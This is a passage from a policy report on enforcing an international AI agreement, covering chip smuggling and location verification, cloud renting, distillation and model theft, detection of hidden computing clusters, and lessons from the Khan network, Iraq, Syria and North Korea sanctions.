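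In the cases that *5G CATS* reviews, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. The controls regulate the sale, but they depend on someone being able to check where a chip goes next and who uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to do this.

### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have some way of checking whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. Site inspections, statements by the companies or electronic location checks could qualify. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the requirement would start within a year of the bill becoming law.

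An electronic check can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong could not appear to be in Singapore, because the round trip between the two cities takes at least 26 milliseconds. Timing is too coarse to distinguish a chip in the Chinese border city of Dandong from one in the North Korean city across the river.

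The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip lobby, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

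A more practical objection is that the committee's text requires only "periodic" audits, which gives a cheat time to move hardware (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Given the replica servers, that looks like a serious flaw. Audits would have to be random or come at very short notice.

No American law yet requires chips to report their location. The defence bill released on 8 December includes new duties for businesses to track their chips, so this could change within weeks. Even then, the checks would cover only new exports, not the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China. They would also only alert the exporter. A government that has obtained chips illegally can disconnect them from the internet and still train on them, and the exporter learns only that they have stopped reporting their location.

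### North Korea, Iran and Russia

These cases and Epoch AI's estimate all concern China. Much less is known about the countries usually called rogue states.

Russia has the clearest record of chips reaching a refusing state. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from trade data, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight AI chips. If all were fully equipped, this one supplier sent Russia nearly 9,000 chips, close to the number in the ten-thousand-chip cluster described earlier.

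No comparable shipment to Iran or North Korea has come to light. In 2007 an Iranian research centre announced a supercomputer built with processors from the American company AMD, despite US sanctions. A South Korean state research institute said in 2025 that North Korean scientists had used Nvidia graphics cards in AI research, but the cards were made for home computers. Since 2017, UN sanctions have barred all countries from selling North Korea electrical machinery, a category that covers chips and servers.

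The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because if investigators notice about a quarter of the chips smuggled into China, they could easily miss an order a hundredth the size. Reselling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and one seller there told the *New York Times* about a single order of 2,000 chips. North Korea could pay such sellers with stolen cryptocurrency. Ten thousand H100s would be 1.5% of the chips that smugglers have probably brought into China, and about 0.05% of the world's stock.

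Chip leakage that makes little difference to China's position could give North Korea everything it needed for a large training run. A coalition that wanted to keep chips from small states would have to account for nearly every chip it made, and China would have to police its own resellers. That is a strong practical reason to include China in an agreement, apart from concerns about what Chinese laboratories might build.

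### Renting chips and copying models

A refusing state can also use chips that stay in another country. American rules generally let Chinese companies rent AI chips in data centres outside China, as long as the customer is not under sanctions and the use is not forbidden. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent. Chinese customers could use at most that many, and probably use far fewer.

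Renting should be easier to control than smuggling, because the provider keeps the hardware and can end the service in minutes. But the provider has to know who the customer is, and a front company can open a cloud account as easily as it can order servers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for "know your customer" rules like those for banks. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspicious customers but not require them to, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The December defence bill would go further by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

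Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, needs even less computing. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but its makers avoid much of the research and computing that the original required. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025, and the US government raised the complaint against Chinese companies in a September 2026 advisory. Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much distillation has helped China, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

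A thief who copies a model's parameters skips training. A one-terabyte file takes less than three hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second, and sixteen H100s would be enough to run it. No government is publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading closed model, but some incidents have come close. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model publicly online about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's secrets about AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves would be obvious candidates to try stealing a model.

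### Export controls on the models themselves

The United States has twice tried to control models as well as chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of some trained models' parameters, but within four months the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

The second attempt, in June 2026, was much blunter. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

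The order showed that a government can cut off a hosted model almost overnight, which no customs service could do with chips. It also gave every ally a reason to look for a model that Washington can't switch off. A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it planned to release for download and to which no export order from Washington applied. British and American government testers found it clearly weaker than the strongest closed models. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for those models.

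Controls on models are hard to enforce once a file leaves the company. SIPRI notes that authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

Some military uses of AI hardly need advanced chips. Gupta and Reddie point to Ukraine, whose forces run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Russia could do the same even under the tightest chip embargo.

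### The Khan network

Smugglers have evaded controls on strategic technology before. The best-known case is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose confession in 2004 preceded Resolution 1540. Khan dealt mainly in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. A weapons programme normally needs thousands of them. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco and took Urenco's designs home to Pakistan.

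Iran was the network's first known foreign customer. It bought drawings and sample parts in 1987, then more drawings and enough parts for about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time. Whether North Korea paid with missile technology is still disputed. Libya placed the biggest order, starting in 1997, for a complete plant with ten thousand centrifuges. It also received a design for a nuclear warhead. Estimates of its spending run to about $100 million, but it never had a working plant.

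The network spread its work over countries where officials were unlikely to ask questions. Its trading hub was Dubai, where companies could re-export goods with few checks. A Malaysian engineering firm made thousands of centrifuge parts and later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, and a South African company built the pipework. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010, and it is still the country that appears most often in the chip cases.

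American and British intelligence had followed the network for years before acting. In October 2003 they learned that parts from Malaysia were on their way from Dubai to Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The owner agreed to send the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers. They missed another, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons in December 2003. The seizure was not the only reason, since Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March 2003, but it gave the negotiators proof that Libya could not explain away.

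Four months before the seizure, President George W. Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. It grew out of an embarrassment in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, then had to release it because no law allowed them to keep the cargo. Governments that join the initiative promise to use their existing powers to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. They can search ships in their own ports or under their own flags, and some countries with large shipping registers have agreed in advance to let the United States board their vessels. More than a hundred governments have endorsed the initiative, but China has not. It has no treaty, budget or headquarters.

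In 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and seized the parts. American officials at first presented this as the first success of the Proliferation Security Initiative, though others later said the operation was separate. Either way, the seizure depended on good intelligence and a cooperative shipowner.

### Chips compared with centrifuge parts

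AI chips are easier to control at the factory than centrifuge parts. Khan's suppliers needed good machine tools, strong metal and careful workers, which they could find in many countries. A workshop like the one his network used in Malaysia could not make H100s. Inspectors at a few plants could record every AI chip as it left the production line, while nobody could have counted the world's centrifuge parts. Chips can also carry a secret key that proves their identity. And they go out of date in a few years, whereas Iran was still running centrifuges based on Khan's 1970s designs in the 2020s.

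Chips are much harder to control after they are sold. Few buyers have an innocent use for centrifuge rotors, so officials who found them on the way to Libya could tell what they were probably for. But banks, universities and film studios all have legitimate uses for servers full of AI chips. Google's chip partner Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, so ten thousand missing ones would not stand out.

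AI chips are also easy to move. Ten thousand H100s fit in 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes before packaging, which a large cargo plane could carry in two or three loads. Stopping ships would therefore catch few of them. The Proliferation Security Initiative doesn't cover AI chips, although its members could add them.

The timing of a seizure also matters. A centrifuge plant takes years to build and more time to produce enough uranium for a bomb, so Libya was still far from a weapon when its parts were intercepted. Iran's main enrichment site became public only in 2002, fifteen years after Iran's first centrifuge purchase, and there was still time for negotiations and inspections. A state that receives ten thousand chips and already has a building with enough power to run them could finish a large training run within months, about as long as an American investigation takes to reach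 an indictment.

Khan's network also dealt in electronic designs. Investigators later found some for a compact nuclear warhead on computers belonging to a Swiss family in the network, and nobody could establish how many copies existed. A government that obtained those designs would still have needed enriched uranium and years of engineering, but to use a stolen AI model it would need only enough chips to run it.

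## Finding hidden computing where inspectors are not welcome

When chips get past an embargo, someone has to find the building where they are kept. The difficulty of finding it depends mostly on whether the government there admits inspectors. A country that has joined an agreement lets inspectors in but may still hide something. If a country hasn't joined, it can refuse them, and other governments then have to rely on photographs, intercepted communications and informants.

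### The evidence with and without inspectors

| Evidence | In a party | In a state that admits nobody | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Records from sellers and buyers | Only the coalition's own sales | Where smuggled chips went |
| Electricity use | Meter readings from utilities | Power lines and substations in satellite images | Whether a heavy user is running AI |
| Satellite images, including heat | Available | Available | What the machines inside are doing |
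| Intercepted communications | Available, though awkward between partners | Available | Training traffic, which stays inside the building |
| Defectors and whistleblowers | Interviews and protected reporting channels | Rare, and at great personal risk | Whether the informant is right |
| Challenge inspections | On request | None | What the chips did before the visit |

Sales records are the best starting point because they limit how much a state can hide. If suppliers sold a country 50,000 chips and inspectors count 48,000, the state can be hiding at most 2,000, plus any that were smuggled in. Worldwide, the count is still rough. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. But the data centres it has located hold only 15% of the chips. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million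 unaccounted for.

Electricity records are a weaker clue. Unlike an office, a data centre draws about the same power day and night, but so do cold stores, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published an estimate of how often a search based on power use would raise a false alarm. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all aluminium smelters to check that none hides a data centre, but that would work only where inspectors can go. A state can also generate power on site, so no utility has a record of it.

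Satellites can observe a country without its permission, so they are especially important for monitoring countries that have not joined a treaty. But a government that knows when satellites pass overhead can schedule its activity around them. India, which never joined the NPT, did this before its nuclear tests of May 1998, and American intelligence agencies had no warning.

Intercepting communications is of limited help because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but only with each other, over cables inside the building. Eavesdroppers are more likely to learn about the site from the phone calls of the people who built it.

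A large data centre needs researchers, electricians and cooling engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would sign an agreement like the one they propose only if fear of AI were already widespread. This is plausible in a country that signed, but much less so in one that did not. Informants can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the United States used his account to argue for the 2003 invasion. He later admitted that he had made it up.

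A challenge inspection lets one party demand a visit to a suspected site in another. Inspectors inside a large data centre could not mistake it for anything else, but the procedure takes time. Under the MIRI draft, an accused party has five days to explain itself before its accuser can ask the governing council to step in. Ten thousand H100s could complete four training runs of 10^24 FLOP in those five days. Governments may also be reluctant to request inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even though several openly accused Syria of hiding weapons.

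### What size of cluster could escape notice

Scher and colleagues rate each detection method for clusters of different sizes. The table combines their ratings for international inspectors with their deadlines for registering clusters and how long each cluster would take to reach the amount of computing the draft bans.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring |
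|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |

On these ratings, a state would find it hard to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors could probably find one of 10,000. It is uncertain whether they would find one of 1,000. Clusters of 100 or fewer are difficult to find because the search depends on paperwork and people.

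Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time the owner could finish a banned run. The timetable is sensible, but it assumes a government that makes owners report their chips, hands over sales records and lets inspectors in. No such timetable exists for a non-party. Scher and colleagues still rate whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market as very useful for clusters as small as sixteen chips. That seems optimistic, since a few people can run sixteen chips and there may be nobody else who knows enough to report them.

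Larger computing sites are easier to find mainly because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and turn nearly all of it into heat. They fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a building that small looks odd. A thousand H100s can use air-cooled equipment like that found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

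Power use becomes less distinctive in the same way. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the amount a hundred H100s need. Millions of other American businesses use about as much.

The 10-megawatt boundary rests largely on one piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested an automatic classifier for finding data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies with better images may do better.

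These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. A state could put a cluster underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm that an underground site is active, but they must be near the site, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

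*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to look for small sites as well as large ones.

### Why detection would fail first

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by the problem each is meant to solve. Its taxonomy divides enforcement into three problems:

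- **Preventing escape from control.** Chips in monitored facilities must not do forbidden work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** New chips must all go to monitored facilities.
- **Detecting hidden capacity.** Inspectors must find existing chips outside those facilities.

Four of the eight proposals set thresholds: the MIRI draft, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The last two also limit hardware speed, which the table converts to H100s.

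| Proposal | Training supervised above | Training banned above | Hardware supervised above | Hardware banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | No limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No threshold | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

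Whether anyone could catch a violator depends largely on the threshold. A state would need more than 30,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year, and satellites would probably reveal a site of that size unless the state worked hard to disguise it. A run of 10^24 FLOP could be completed in the same time with 32 H100s, which fit in four servers.

The paper's main finding is that as thresholds fall, detecting hidden clusters becomes unworkable before monitoring known facilities or controlling new chips does. A lower threshold makes those other two tasks more expensive but does not change them much. In a monitored facility, inspectors know where the chips are and can cut the power as a last resort. New chips come from a handful of factories that governments could watch or, at worst, shut down. But a smaller hidden cluster gives off fewer signs, and more ordinary buildings resemble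 it. Thresholds would also have to keep falling as training methods improve.

Despite this, two of the eight proposals, by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no measures for finding hidden facilities.

If governments fully controlled new chips, inspectors would have to search only once, for the chips that existed when the agreement began. The paper treats such control as technically achievable today. Chip smuggling into China suggests it would be much harder in practice, and every chip that leaks out adds to what inspectors must find. The paper also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, gaming cards, how the United States and China would check on each other, and what should happen after someone finds a violation, all of which would matter a great deal in a real dispute.

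### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was an early member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the reactors and material that Iraq had declared, but the rules of the time gave them no routine way to inspect anything else. Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the secret programme grew to employ thousands of people.

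Foreign intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear program. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*. UN inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq enriched uranium mainly with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it.

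The method needed a great deal of electricity, as AI does. Iraq supplied its main plant, at Tarmiya, through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre runs on buried power lines today, because the digging would take a long time and satellites would show it. Tarmiya is a reason to be less confident, although satellites now photograph the ground far more often than they did in the 1980s.

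Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the war. In April 1991 the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. A defector described the electromagnetic equipment, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. In September they found documents in Baghdad showing that Iraq had been working on a bomb design.

The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report much more, including research, imports and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, often on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline.

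The MIRI draft would avoid the IAEA's original mistake by giving inspectors access to undeclared sites from the beginning. But they would have nothing like the swabs, which can pick up uranium particles in a building years after the work has stopped. An ordinary chip keeps no trace of a finished training run once the operator has wiped the storage. Inspectors who arrived late might find ten thousand chips and be unable to tell what they had been used for.

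### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

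Inspectors soon found that Syria's declaration did not match documents, interviews and chemical samples, which gave them reason to think it was incomplete. By early 2015, for example, they had detected traces of sarin and another nerve agent, VX, at a military research site where Syria had declared neither. In April 2017, Syrian forces used sarin in an attack on Khan Shaykhun.

The OPCW therefore knew that something was missing, but it didn't know how much or where. In July 2020 its executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights under the convention. Inspectors had reported 26 problems with the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially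 large quantities of agents and munitions.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now believes that more than a hundred others may have been part of the programme. Inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. They interviewed former weapons experts, copied boxes of documents and took samples from decaying buried barrels, which contained chemical warfare agents.

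In May 2026, they found actual weapons at undeclared sites in the north and centre of the country. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, says there were more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

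In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). These were the first weapons Syria had destroyed under the convention since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). By October Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). A first chemical missile was destroyed in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

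The inspectors have struggled even with a cooperative government. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. After Assad's fall, Israel complicated the search by bombing places where it believed chemical weapons remained. War in the region forced the OPCW's team to leave Syria in March 2026, and it returned only after security improved. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

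For twelve years, inspectors were right that Syria's declaration was false, but they found the weapons only after the government changed. Inspection was fairly good at raising doubts but did a poor job of disarming a state that resisted. A hidden computing cluster would be harder for inspectors in one respect, because a government could copy a trained model abroad in an afternoon and then let them into an empty building, whereas Syria's old rockets were still there to find in 2026.

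### Proving that nothing is there

It is harder for a government to prove that it has no nuclear weapons than to prove that it has one, which it can do by exploding it. To prove that it has none, it would have to open every place where one might be, and critics could still ask about somewhere else. Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors deal with this problem. Inspectors check the specific claims in declarations. They look for omissions and contradictions, as the OPCW did in Syria. They also add up the supply of something scarce and account for as much of it as they can, which limits how much could be missing. This last method suits AI chips better than chemicals because only a few companies make the chips.

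Iraq in 2003 is the clearest example of what can happen when a state can't prove that it has no banned weapons. It had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, much of that in secret and without adequate records, so it could not later show what had happened to them. UN inspectors returned in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no active weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles.

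Saddam Hussein had made things worse by obstructing inspectors during the 1990s. He feared that they would learn how his security services protected him and that his enemies would use this information to attack. He had some grounds for this fear. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection effort to eavesdrop on Iraq's military communications.

An AI agreement would create the same conflict. To confirm that a Chinese data centre was obeying the rules, American inspectors might have to learn how many chips it had, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. That information would also show how quickly China could mobilise computing in a crisis. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how this conflict can escalate. A government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts, and opponents of the agreement use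 those doubts to demand more access. Better analysis may not help, because a tool that detects cheating in limited data can also extract secrets from it.

Governments make a political decision about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists had not calculated either number. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

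Finding evidence does not necessarily settle the dispute either. When UN officials described the Syrian discovery to the Security Council in June 2026, Britain called it further proof of Assad's deception, while Russia's delegate said that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. If inspectors found a suspicious building full of chips, the accused state and its allies would probably attack the inspectors' credibility in the same way.

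Daley recommends that governments test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, and measure both what the methods can detect and what secrets they reveal. One group of scientists spent two decades on such work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, a pace far too slow for AI. Daley concentrates on a more modest agreement than the MIRI draft. Under this agreement, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This would require less certainty, because a country that failed to detect one hidden run could still continue its own work.

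The stricter the ban, the more an undetected cluster matters. A hidden cluster of ten thousand H100s would be small beside the leading laboratories' data centres if ordinary development continued, but it could host the largest training project in the world if everyone else stopped. Parties to a strict ban would have to worry about non-parties as well as each other. A party that wanted to cheat could also put its chips in a friendly country that had never agreed to admit inspectors.

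## Sanctions and inducements: the record with North Korea

When governments discover a forbidden project in another country, they can try to stop it without force by penalizing refusal or rewarding compliance. They have tried both on North Korea since 1993. They offered it oil, reactors and better relations, and after those offers failed, the Security Council banned most of its exports. North Korea now has about 60 nuclear warheads and is expanding the plants that make material for more.

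### From membership to the first test

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had promised it nuclear power stations. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it took more than six years, and inspectors arrived only in May 1992. A small reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital, had been running since 1986. Its spent fuel contained plutonium, which can form the core of a bomb.

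North Korea told the inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, when a bomb takes several kilograms. But plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so inspectors can tell from a sample how long ago someone purified it. Their samples indicated several rounds of separation, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

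The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with China and Pakistan abstaining. In June, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past production. The Clinton administration prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and came back with an offer to negotiate, and on 21 October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

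Under this agreement, North Korea shut down the reactor and stopped building two larger ones, while IAEA inspectors watched. In return, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bomb material. An international consortium would build the reactors, with a target date of 2003. North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until the key parts of the new reactors were ready for delivery.

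The freeze lasted eight years. The oil often came late, partly because many members of Congress disliked paying for it. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly begun work on enriching uranium, with help from the Khan network. American officials confronted the North Koreans in October 2002 and said afterwards that they had admitted the programme. North Korea denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

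The legality of North Korea's announcement that it was leaving the treaty is still disputed. North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest of the treaty's three-month notice period in 1993. Critics replied that a state cannot reuse a ten-year-old notice, or escape responsibility for existing violations by leaving. The treaty's members have never ruled on the question. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to decide whether the country was still a member. Avoiding the decision also meant that the first state to leave the treaty faced no agreed penalty for doing so.

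The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council took no action against the country until it test-fired missiles in July 2006. China hosted talks in the meantime, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons in return for aid and security assurances. On 9 October 2006 it exploded its first nuclear device. The yield was probably less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

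### Sanctions, and the end of the UN panel

Five days after the test, the Security Council unanimously ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and barred countries from selling it heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries. The Council issued these orders under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so they bind North Korea whether or not it is still in the NPT. In 2009, after a second test, the Council set up a Panel of Experts to investigate violations. But it did not restrict most of North Korea's ordinary trade until 2016 and 2017, when it banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped oil imports and told every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

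Those later sanctions hurt North Korea, whose exports fell by 86% in 2018, by South Korean estimates. In February 2019 its leader, Kim Jong Un, told President Trump he would dismantle Yongbyon if the United States lifted most of those sanctions. Trump thought the offer too small because North Korea had enrichment plants elsewhere, and the talks failed. So the pressure had produced an offer, but more than twelve years after the first test, when North Korea already had an arsenal to protect.

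Support for the sanctions then broke down. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed a resolution to tighten them, their first veto of North Korea sanctions. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, was soon buying North Korean shells and missiles in violation of resolutions it had voted for. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the Panel of Experts, which had been investigating those shipments. China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April.

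The sanctions themselves survived because they have no expiry date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel needed a fresh vote every year, so a single veto could end it. An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by giving inspectors a mandate that continues until the members vote to end it.

In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members pool intelligence and publish reports. The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts, who could slow its work and soften its findings but also made them harder to dismiss. The new team has no Russian or Chinese members and no authority from the Security Council.

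### The position in late 2026

SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 North Korea had assembled perhaps 60 warheads and had enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 90. The number assembled was ten higher than a year earlier and thirty higher than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026).

North Korea is still expanding its uranium enrichment. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that in September the IAEA described a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades (linked sets of centrifuges). North Korea built an extension to its older Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). IAEA inspectors have been shut out since 2009, so the agency relies mainly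 on satellite images. It can see construction but cannot measure the plants' output or stop the work.

Enforcement of the sanctions varies between governments. Cambodia has seized three ships carrying North Korean cargo, as Kim reported in *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (2026). In October the European Union sanctioned North Koreans and Russian organisations that it accused of helping the weapons programmes, according to Reddy's *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (2026). But a human rights group quoted in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) says that coal exports have recovered through a shipping network that runs through China and Russia.

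At least 17 countries also still host North Korean workers, nearly seven years after the deadline for sending them home. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where some build military drones. Between 10,000 and 20,000 went home from China from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived there in the year to January 2026. Russia disguises many of its North Korean workers by giving them student visas. The wide ranges reflect how hard it is for outsiders to count workers without the host country's help.

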